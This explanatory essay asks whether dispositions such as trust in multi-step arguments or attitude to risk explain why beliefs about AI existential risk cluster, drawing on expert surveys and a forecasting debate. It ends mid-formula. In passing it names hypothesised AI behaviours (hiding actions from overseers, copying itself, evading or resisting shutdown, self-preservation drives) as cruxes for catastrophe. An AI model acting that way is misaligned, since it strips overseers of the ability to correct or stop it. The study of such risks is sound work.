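# Do shared dispositions explain why beliefs about AI risk go together?

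## The beliefs that go together, and what a disposition would explain

Researchers, officials and the public disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. People often state their view as P(doom), their own probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, and these estimates vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put it above 10% within a decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In a group of 22 forecasters and experts that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together, the concerned members gave 20% by 2100 and the sceptical members gave 0.12%.

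Each of these numbers rests on several narrower beliefs, which tend to go together. People who expect AI soon also tend to expect that it will pursue its own goals and escape control, while sceptics tend to reject all of these beliefs. One family of explanations attributes this pattern to a disposition, meaning a lasting tendency, such as a trait, a habit of reasoning or an attitude, that shapes a person's judgments on many subjects. For example, the online essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* attributes the inaction of machine-learning researchers more to an implicit sense that things go well by default than to any confident belief about the technology. The rival explanation, which requires no such disposition, is that accepting one of the beliefs may give a person good reason to accept the next.

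### Four cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's overall view of AI risk. Four of them come up again and again:

- How soon will advanced AI arrive, if it arrives at all?
- Will it have goals of its own, or will it stay a tool?
- Can people switch it off when it misbehaves?
- How well will governments, companies and the public respond?

Even specialists disagree widely about timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that outdo human workers at every task, by 2047. The review also covers a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another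 quarter gave it only 30%.

Whether humanity could lose control of AI is just as contested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the abilities that would have to improve first, including long-term planning, hiding actions from overseers and resisting shutdown. Philosophers dispute how much resistance to shutdown matters. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the usual presentations of the problem support the claim that difficulty in shutting AI down would be catastrophic, and argues that a clearer understanding of the problem may raise difficulties for traditional arguments for existential risk.

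Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, arrange much the same questions as four ways for humanity to survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that leave people unharmed, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Their horizon is a few thousand years, so they ask whether AI will become extremely powerful rather than how soon. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so P(doom) is the chance that the barriers fail, times the chance that a ban fails given that the barriers have failed, and so on down the list.

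Someone who gives each of the four routes a 10% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, puts the chance that all four fail at 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Someone who gives each route 90% puts it at 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that reasonable disagreements about single routes compound into huge disagreements about the total. But a person reaches either extreme only by leaning the same way on every route, which is why it matters that the beliefs go together. Someone who gives two routes 90% and two routes 10% ends up at 0.8%. If people leaned towards hope or gloom on each route by a separate coin toss, only one in eight would lean the same way on all four.

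Most disagreement over these questions is about what will happen and why. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies the points on which speakers in podcast debates about AI risk disagree. On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about causal models (how one thing leads to another) and 26% were about forecasts, compared with 29% and 11% of the premises in general. So whatever ties the beliefs together has to affect judgments of fact, and a difference in moral values would not be enough.

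### Field's survey of AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, wanted to know how one prominent AI researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, could put P(doom) at 99% while another, Yann LeCun, put it at practically zero. Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people and got 111 responses (10%). Most of the recipients had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest were about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the participants of one AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship.

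The questionnaire defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Its main part was a set of nine statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To write the statements, Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to worrying about AI from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, then reworded the top nine. The last three columns below give the average rating in each profession.

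| Statement, in brief | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far off to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs may have a welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| 5. Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
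| 6. We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field then correlated the answers. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variance that two sets of answers have in common. A network diagram shows the five statements with the strongest correlations (4, 5, 6, 7 and 9), plus a question about when people want AGI built. Lines join only items whose correlation is at least .25 and statistically significant. Field interprets the diagram as showing two worldviews. In the "controllable tool" view, AIs will have no goals, the risks are overstated and the off switch works. In the "uncontrollable agent"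 view, AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers ought to be concerned.

The pattern is real, but looser than the two names suggest. A correlation of .25 means that two answers share about 6% of their variance. The shares in the table also overlap. Since 43% think the risks are overstated and 77% think researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. The drawing rule, taken literally, admits only positive correlations. It will split a single scale from reassured to worried into two clusters, because sceptical statements correlate positively with each other, as do worried ones, and the negative correlations between the two kinds are left out. Field identified the clusters by eye and by theme, without a factor analysis, which would test how many dimensions the answers need.

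The diagram barely covers the timing crux, because its "timelines" are the dates when people want AGI, not when they expect it. These preferences do go with beliefs. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the off-switch statement, and those who wanted it never averaged 1.8. Statement 1 comes closest to a forecast, and Field describes it as highly correlated with other beliefs, but it combines a date with a judgment about priorities. The statement on AI welfare correlates only minimally with the rest, so not all of the beliefs go together.

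Professions differ most on the off switch and on whether people overstate the risks, and very little on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. These gaps need careful interpretation because the group of safety researchers is probably very small. Every average for the group is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests about seven people, most of them from the same fellowship. Even so small a group can change a correlation substantially. By a rough calculation from the published averages, using group sizes of 7, 55 and 14, the differences between professions alone would produce a correlation of about .14 between statements 5 and 6, even if the two answers were unrelated within each profession.

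Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew these ideas tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The data are equally consistent with concern leading to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read the safety literature. The link is also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −.23 with the view that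 the risks are overstated, which is about 5% of the variance.

An experiment inside the survey could in principle have settled the direction of influence. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a baseline, a WIRED article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Answers moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance, and the contrasting texts drew similar reactions. Field takes this as support for robust worldviews, but the experiment is too weak to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and a few minutes with one excerpt is little exposure for professionals who may have met the argument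 before.

The public's estimates of the risk can change much more in one sitting. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Of those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. The audience chose to attend and answered right after hearing the case, so the result shows that newcomers' estimates change easily but is weak evidence of where they settle a month later.

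Field's sample has the same weakness in a milder form. Nine in ten invitees did not answer, and Field acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The survey is good evidence that some of these beliefs go together among some AI experts, but it cannot show why.

### What a disposition would do

To say that a disposition explains the pattern is to make a claim about a latent variable, something nobody observes directly but which researchers infer from the pattern of answers it is supposed to produce. It is also a claim about a common cause: one thing produces several beliefs, so that they correlate without influencing one another. The simplest statement of both ideas is the one-factor model, which also underlies many attitude scales (sets of questionnaire items whose combined score is meant to measure one attitude):

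$$x_i = \lambda_i \theta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's position on belief $i$, and $\theta$ is the person's level of the disposition. The factor loading $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the link between them. Everything else that affects belief $i$, from a paper the person happened to read to a slip in filling out the form, goes into $\varepsilon_i$. Put $x_i$ and $\theta$ on a standard scale, with mean 0 and variance 1. Assume that the $\varepsilon$ terms are unrelated to $\theta$ and to one another. The correlation between two beliefs is then the average of their product:

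$$\operatorname{corr}(x_i, x_j) = E[(\lambda_i\theta + \varepsilon_i)(\lambda_j\theta + \varepsilon_j)] = \lambda_i\lambda_j E[\theta^2] = \lambda_i\lambda_j$$

The other three terms of the product average to zero, because each contains an $\varepsilon$ that is unrelated to whatever multiplies it.

Suppose that the belief that AI will have its own goals loads .8 on some disposition, and the belief that nobody will be able to switch it off loads .7. The model then implies a correlation of .8 × .7 = .56 between the two beliefs. The disposition explains 64% of the variance in the first belief and 49% in the second. Among people with the same level of the disposition, the two beliefs would be uncorrelated. Much weaker loadings are enough to produce a line in Field's diagram. Two loadings of .5 imply a correlation of .25, and the disposition then explains only a quarter of the variance in each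 belief.

Testing a one-factor model requires at least four beliefs. With three, the model has three loadings to fit three correlations, so it can fit almost any pattern of positive correlations. Four beliefs give six correlations for four loadings, so the data can contradict the model.

Even a good fit would leave open where the correlations come from. There are at least four possibilities:

1. Inference from belief to belief. If future AIs will be tools without goals, they will have no reason to resist the off switch, so anyone who accepts statement 4 has grounds for accepting statement 6.
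2. A common cause in the person. A general expectation that things turn out fine, say, would lower someone's estimate of every danger separately, with no reasoning from one to the next.
3. Learning from the same people. A fellowship, a laboratory or a circle of friends can pass on a whole package of views. That too is a common cause, but it lies outside the person, and it need not affect judgments on any other subject.
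4. An artefact of the questionnaire. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever a form puts in front of them, and in Field's survey all three "tool" statements are worded sceptically and both "agent" statements are worded with concern. Statements 5 and 9 also come close to asking one question twice.

The choice of questions matters as well as their wording. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open-ended question, what worried them most about AI. The team found "a very different story" from the headlines about extinction. Responses to a list of nine statements about catastrophe can only show how views on catastrophe go together.

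The four explanations can all be partly true, so the dispute is over how much each contributes. A correlation of .56 between two beliefs might come entirely from a disposition with loadings of .8 and .7. Equally, a disposition with loadings of .5 and .5 might contribute .25, and inference, shared teachers and the form itself the remaining .31.

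## People differ in how far they trust long arguments

One possible shared disposition is a willingness to act on arguments with several abstract steps and little direct evidence. The case for expecting an AI catastrophe is usually an argument of this kind. In a common version, the premises are that companies will build AI that outperforms people at almost everything, that this AI will try to stay switched on and gather resources whatever its goals are (instrumental convergence), and that nobody knows how to guarantee it has the goals its makers intended. The conclusion is that an AI with the wrong goals would resist correction and win, because it would be more capable than its opponents.

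The strongest version of this view is that a person's general attitude to long arguments affects their position on every crux. Some people accept an argument's conclusion if they can find no fault in it. They will tend to conclude that AI will arrive soon, have goals, resist being switched off and outmanoeuvre governments, because there is a step-by-step case for each. Others don't expect something until they have seen it, or something like it, happen. They can appeal to experience on every crux, since past machines have been tools, people have generally kept dangerous technology under control, and inventions take decades to spread. Neither kind of person has to infer their position on one crux from their position on another. The view would also explain why long debates change so few minds, since the two kinds of people disagree about how much a good argument should count.

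### The inside view and the outside view

Forecasters can estimate from the details of a case and a model of how it works, which is called the inside view, or from the record of similar cases, which is called the outside view. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view if they add up the weeks that plumbing, wiring and tiling should take, and the outside view if they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. The second estimate will probably be longer, because the neighbours ran into delays that nobody would have planned for. The weakness of the outside view is that someone has to decide which cases are similar.

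That choice matters a great deal for AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-month debate between the concerned group that gave 20% and the sceptics who gave 0.12%. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both are outside views of a sort, but most of the concerned group's case was an inside view. One of its members told a sceptic that "sticking close to reference classes is like less appropriate in this domain".

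The disagreement is older than the debate about AI. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes a friend in business who could not find recruits with "the basic skill of believing arguments". The friend thought that anyone who meets a valid argument should accept its conclusion, welcome or not. There are good reasons for this rule. Someone who accepts every premise and sees that the conclusion follows, but still rejects it, holds beliefs that cannot all be true. Someone who waits for precedent will also fail to anticipate any event that is the first of its kind.

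Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that this "would be a terrible idea", as he put it in the version on his blog Slate Star Codex. He thought he could out-argue most uneducated people on almost any topic, so they would be unwise to believe whatever he had argued last. He is in the same position when he reads specialists. As a young man he found books of pseudohistory convincing, then found their critics just as convincing, and then the replies to the critics. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to mean giving up after repeated failure. Alexander uses it for a sensible refusal to change one's mind over arguments that one can't judge.

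Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows when the refusal is sensible. Suppose a claim starts at 1%, and a reader would find the case for it convincing 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Being convinced multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability to about 1.5%. A reader who is better at spotting bad arguments on the subject might also be convinced 90% of the time if the claim were true, but only 5% of the time if it were false. For that reader, being convinced multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the probability to about 15%. So two people can reasonably give the same argument very different weight if they differ in how well they spot errors. Spotting errors is a skill as much as a temperament, and people's ability to do it may vary from one subject to the next.

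The sceptics in the debate sounded a lot like Alexander. One said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Another had come to distrust thought experiments after spending time on them at college. Many also complained that the argument was too long, since too many things would have to go wrong, one after another, for humanity to go extinct by 2100.

But the concerned group also objected to long arguments. One of its members pointed out that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With made-up numbers, four steps to extinction at 20% each give a 0.16% chance of extinction. Three conditions for survival at 60% each give a 22% chance of survival, and so a 78% chance of extinction. Both sides distrust long chains of steps, but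 they disagree about which outcome needs one. If a disposition separates them, it is probably how much they trust theory without precedent, more than how they react to the number of steps.

### What a difference in weight does to a forecast

The simplest model of this disposition is a weighted average:

$$\text{belief} = w \times (\text{the argument's estimate}) + (1 - w) \times (\text{the base rate})$$

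The base rate is how often similar things have happened, and $w$ is the weight a person gives to arguments. Suppose everyone agrees that the argument for catastrophe, taken at face value, gives a probability of 30%, and that the base rate from past technologies is 0.1%. A person with $w$ = 0.8 then believes the probability is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 24%. A person with $w$ = 0.05 believes it is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 1.6%. They differ only in $w$, since both have read the same argument, found the same faults in it and consulted the same record.

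That is enough to produce the concerned group's median of 20%, which needs a weight of about .67. The sceptics' median of 0.12% is harder to reproduce. Even $w$ = .05 gives a figure 13 times as high, and reaching 0.12% takes a weight of .0007. Hardly anyone distrusts arguments that much. Averaging log odds instead of probabilities would help, since $w$ = .05 then gives 0.14%.

The other remedy is to apply the weight to each step. Suppose that catastrophe requires four steps, and that for each one the argument gives a probability of 75% and the record gives 10%. A person with $w$ = .8 puts each step at 62% and all four at about 15%. A person with $w$ = .05 puts each step at about 13% and all four at 0.03%. A roughly fivefold difference on each step becomes a nearly 500-fold difference in P(doom).

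The same formula shows which beliefs the disposition should tie together. Write $a_i$ for the argument's estimate on crux $i$ and $b_i$ for the base rate. A person's belief is then $b_i + w(a_i - b_i)$, and if people differ only in $w$, the covariance between two beliefs is

$$\operatorname{cov}(x_i, x_j) = (a_i - b_i)(a_j - b_j)\operatorname{Var}(w)$$

When theory and precedent agree on a question about AI, $a_i - b_i$ is zero and trust in arguments has no effect on what people believe. Trust in arguments should therefore divide people most on the questions where theory and precedent differ most.

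However, we can't infer someone's $w$ from their forecast alone. Someone who puts P(doom) at 0.1% may distrust all long arguments, or may generally trust them but think this one is bad.

### The adversarial collaboration

The best evidence on how the two temperaments behave in practice comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions) exchanged arguments about threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much. Alexander thinks that arguments often deserve distrust, but he suspected that the sceptics had not had enough time to consider these ones. He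 wrote that many participants had hardly encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction before.

So the institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to pin down why they disagree. Besides the 2024 report, the team published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament; nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. The search for this second group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

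Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six gave a reason from outside the debate, namely that policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

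Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap and found moderate evidence against one of them, that the two sides had not understood each other. In a closing survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' lists for the concerned group largely matched that group's own, and vice versa. The team concedes that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument.

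#### Conditional forecasts

A second explanation was that the groups expected different things in the short term. If so, they should agree about the risk once they assume the same near-term events. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes that would be settled by 2030, and the team turned the most promising into forecasting questions, most of them ten-minute exercises. For each event $C$, a participant gave the chance that it happens and P(doom) if it does. The team then worked out P(doom) if it does not:

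$$P(\text{doom} \mid \text{not } C) = \frac{P(\text{doom}) - P(C)\,P(\text{doom} \mid C)}{1 - P(C)}$$

The table gives the median answers on six of the questions. The concerned group started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.10%. "Alignment" means getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: P(doom) if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: P(doom) if it happens |
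|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that leading AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own P(doom) | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
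| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

The row on a theoretical solution seems to reflect the disposition. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance. It would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. The sceptics would respond to events instead. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold.

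However, a panel chosen by the concerned team would have judged whether the theoretical solution counted, so sceptics may have been discounting the panel's verdict rather than the theory. Even after the alarming finding about shutdown, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1%, far below the concerned group. Sceptics had other reasons for low estimates, and a prominent one was that killing every human is very hard. That does not fully explain the gap, because the groups also differed on whether AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among sceptics.

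No near-term question came close to ending the disagreement. The best was the one about shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, learning the answer would shrink the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 points to an expected 21.5. Most of that change would come from the event not happening, which would reassure the concerned side a little.

#### Whose change of mind would count

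The team also measured how much each participant expected to learn from each question. Their "value of information" is the expected change in a forecast, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C) \,\|\, P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C) \,\|\, P(U)\big)$$

Here $U$ is the catastrophe, and $D(p \,\|\, q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ measures how far a new probability $p$ is from an old one $q$. Dividing a crux's value by the value of knowing whether $U$ will happen gives a percentage. For example, a person might give $U$ a 20% chance and a crux a 35% chance, and would move to 28% on $U$ if the crux happened and 15.7% if it did not. Learning whether the crux happens is then worth about 2% as much to them as knowing whether $U$ will happen.

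By this measure, each side's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. News that superforecasters had become worried was worth 1.15% of a crystal ball to the median sceptic, and news that alignment researchers had become less worried was worth 2.43% to the median concerned participant. A change of mind on the other side was worth much less, at 0.43% to the concerned group and nothing to the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is plain deference. They think participants probably reasoned that if people whose judgment they trust had changed their minds, there must be new evidence that would convince them too.

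This result complicates the theory that trust in arguments alone explains why beliefs about AI risk go together. The participants differed in whom they trusted as well as in what kind of reasoning they trusted, which also fits the rival explanation that people learn their views from a shared social circle.

#### The next thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups expected different things in the long run, but their long-run forecasts were surprisingly similar. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm in the next thousand years, counting extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in well-being (medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned). 80,000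 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) lists this among the most thought-provoking results of the institute's work.

The groups differ on timing. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of such harm before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the millennium. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, while three sceptics said never. The near-agreement is partly due to the looser question. For AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was still 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%.

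Still, no one can use a record of similar cases to predict what AI will do by 3023. Sceptics who put 30% on severe harm must have relied on some theory of where the technology leads, so they are willing to speculate. They seem to apply the outside view to speed, expecting big changes to happen but to take centuries.

#### Differences beyond AI

The last explanation, and the one closest to a disposition, was that the groups have different worldviews that extend beyond AI. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity would die out within decades after surviving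 for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity would carry on alongside something smarter than itself.

This observation comes from people who read the forum and sat in on the calls. The project did not measure trust in theory, so it provides no correlation between that trust and P(doom), either among these 22 people or in general. The organisers also picked people with opposite forecasts, took the sceptics mostly from among superforecasters, and looked for concerned participants who could present their side's views clearly. Selecting people this way would produce some difference in how the groups argue.

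The team also suggests that future research could ask whether the two groups differ in personality. The sceptics spent more time on each question, met deadlines more often and answered emails more readily, which might mean that they are more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to experience. Both traits belong to the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits, but these ideas are untested. Punctuality in a project paid by the hour is weak evidence of character. A full-time researcher with a demanding job would also look less conscientious by this standard than a forecaster with more free time.

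### Does the position dictate the style of argument?

The main objection to this theory is that it may have cause and effect the wrong way round. People who predict a break with precedent have to argue in steps, because they have no precedent to cite, while people who predict continuity can just point to the record. Suppose two people have the same $w$ but hold opposite views on AI because they have different friends or know different facts. In a debate, one will talk about instrumental convergence and the other about base rates, and an observer would wrongly conclude that they differ in how they reason.

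The debate gives this objection some support, because both sides switched styles when it suited their case. Sceptics argued that AI trained on human data would absorb human values, that deception uses up resources and so makes a system perform worse, and that advanced AIs would want to stop the development of deadlier ones. These are theoretical claims about systems that did not exist, no better grounded in precedent than the claims the sceptics distrusted. Concerned participants extrapolated trends in computing power and cited the fate of other species. One of them lowered an estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* in wiping out other human species was less bleak than expected, although under the theory concerned participants should give less weight to this kind of outside-view evidence.

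However, the objection doesn't explain where the positions came from. Nine of the eleven sceptics had been successful forecasters, mostly of geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, where the past is a good guide. They may well have already had a habit of starting from base rates when they first considered AI. That habit would still be a disposition, even if they learned it through forecasting. The debate can't show whether this explanation or the objection is right, because everyone in it had a position on AI before anyone recorded how they reasoned.

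### What would test it

We lack a measure of how far the same people trust multi-step arguments on subjects unrelated to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether the difference in trust would persist in other debates, whether it is related to professional training or personality, and whether people who trust theory forecast better or worse.

To measure this trust with the weighted average, a study could give people a dozen unfamiliar claims, say about an economic reform, an archaeological puzzle and a proposed medical treatment, each with an argument in several steps and a record of similar cases. For each claim, participants would state the probability the argument would justify if it were sound, the probability they would infer from the record, and the probability they believe. Someone who answers 40%, 2% and 10% gives the argument a weight of (10 − 2)/(40 − 2), or about .21. Asking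 for all three numbers separates people who distrust arguments in general from people who think that this particular argument proves little.

If trust in arguments is a disposition, people who give arguments more weight on one subject should tend to do so on unrelated subjects too. A person's average weight should then predict their answers on the AI cruxes, especially where theory and precedent disagree. If people's existing positions instead determine how far they trust an argument, the weight should vary by subject with what they already believe, and the average should predict little about AI. Some of the arguments must have reassuring conclusions, because otherwise a person who simply expects the worst will look like one who trusts arguments.

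The best subjects would be people who have not yet formed a view on AI, such as an audience of newcomers like the one at the Harvard book event. Researchers would measure their weights first and then present the case for AI risk. The test would also need far more people than the 22 in the adversarial collaboration. With 22 participants, a correlation has to exceed about .42 to be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 85 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3, which would explain 9% of the variance.

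## People differ in their attitude to risk and uncertainty

A simpler proposal is that cautious people worry about AI and bold people don't. On this view, the caution that leads people to buy extra insurance, keep their savings in the bank and read the leaflet that comes with their medicine also makes them worry about AI.

The best argument for this explanation is that informed people can come down on either side of each crux, so their attitude to risk can sway them. Someone cautious who can't tell whether people will be able to switch off an advanced AI will tend to assume that they won't, because wrongly assuming that they will would be much worse. The same caution leads to the worried answer on timing, goals and governments. Someone bold gives the technology the benefit of the doubt each time. Field's survey fits this account, since experts who wanted AGI never to be built were far more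 doubtful that people could switch off an advanced AI than experts who wanted AGI soon.

But "caution" covers three attitudes that need not go together:

- Risk aversion is preferring a sure outcome to a gamble of equal or somewhat higher average value.
- Ambiguity aversion is preferring known odds to unknown ones.
- Precaution is a rule about the burden of proof. A new technology has to wait until its makers show that it is safe, and nobody has to show first that it is dangerous.

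Someone who likes taking risks may still dislike ambiguity. A poker player, for example, may love gambling at known odds but refuse to bet on a game whose rules nobody has explained. However, *Ambiguity tolerance in organizations*, a review of research on how people handle unclear situations, reports a strong positive correlation between willingness to take risks and tolerance of ambiguity. People who take risks in their own lives may also be cautious at work. A drug regulator who plays poker at weekends may still demand trials before approving a pill.

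### Risk aversion and the odds

In standard decision theory, a person picks the option with the highest expected utility:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $u(x_i)$ is how much the person values it. Beliefs determine $p$ and preferences determine $u$. Risk aversion is a property of $u$, meaning that each extra dollar or year of life adds less value than the one before.

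Suppose someone values an amount of money at its square root, and can choose between $1,000 for certain and a coin toss that pays $2,000 on heads. The certain $1,000 is worth √1000, or 31.6, to them. The coin toss is worth half of √2000, or 22.4, the same as a certain $500. They therefore take the $1,000, even though they agree that the coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. They would prefer the gamble only if the chance of winning were above about 71%.

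Suppose a second person cares only about average winnings but thinks the coin lands heads a quarter of the time. They also value the toss at $500 and take the $1,000. You can't tell from their choices that the first person is acting on a preference and the second on a false belief about the coin. Similarly, someone who wants to halt AI development may think that catastrophe is likely, or may think it unlikely but too terrible to gamble on.

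The theory keeps $p$ and $u$ separate because the badness of a catastrophe already counts in full through $u$. A person who also raises $p$ because the outcome is bad counts that badness twice.

Risk aversion can have a very large effect on what people want done, but it gives nobody a reason to answer the four cruxes differently, because they are questions of fact. It also could not alone have produced the gap between 20% and 0.12% in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, because those figures are probabilities.

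### How risk aversion changes policy

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a society with an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Using it for $T$ years raises consumption per person from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, where $g$ is the growth rate. Each year also brings a risk of extinction $\delta$, so the chance of surviving is $e^{-\delta T}$. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors consume the same amount for ever after. If death has a utility of zero, the best $T$ is the one that maximises

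$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

One more year of use costs $\delta u(c)$ in expected lives lost and gains $g\,c\,u'(c)$ in extra consumption, where $u'(c)$ is the value of a little more consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal, at the consumption level $c^*$ where

$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}, \qquad v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

The quantity $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, whose year of life is worth about $250,000 and who consumes about $40,000 a year. If growth is 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year, $g/\delta$ is 10. The AI is then worth using until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

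How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, $\gamma$. For $\gamma$ above 1, Jones uses the utility function

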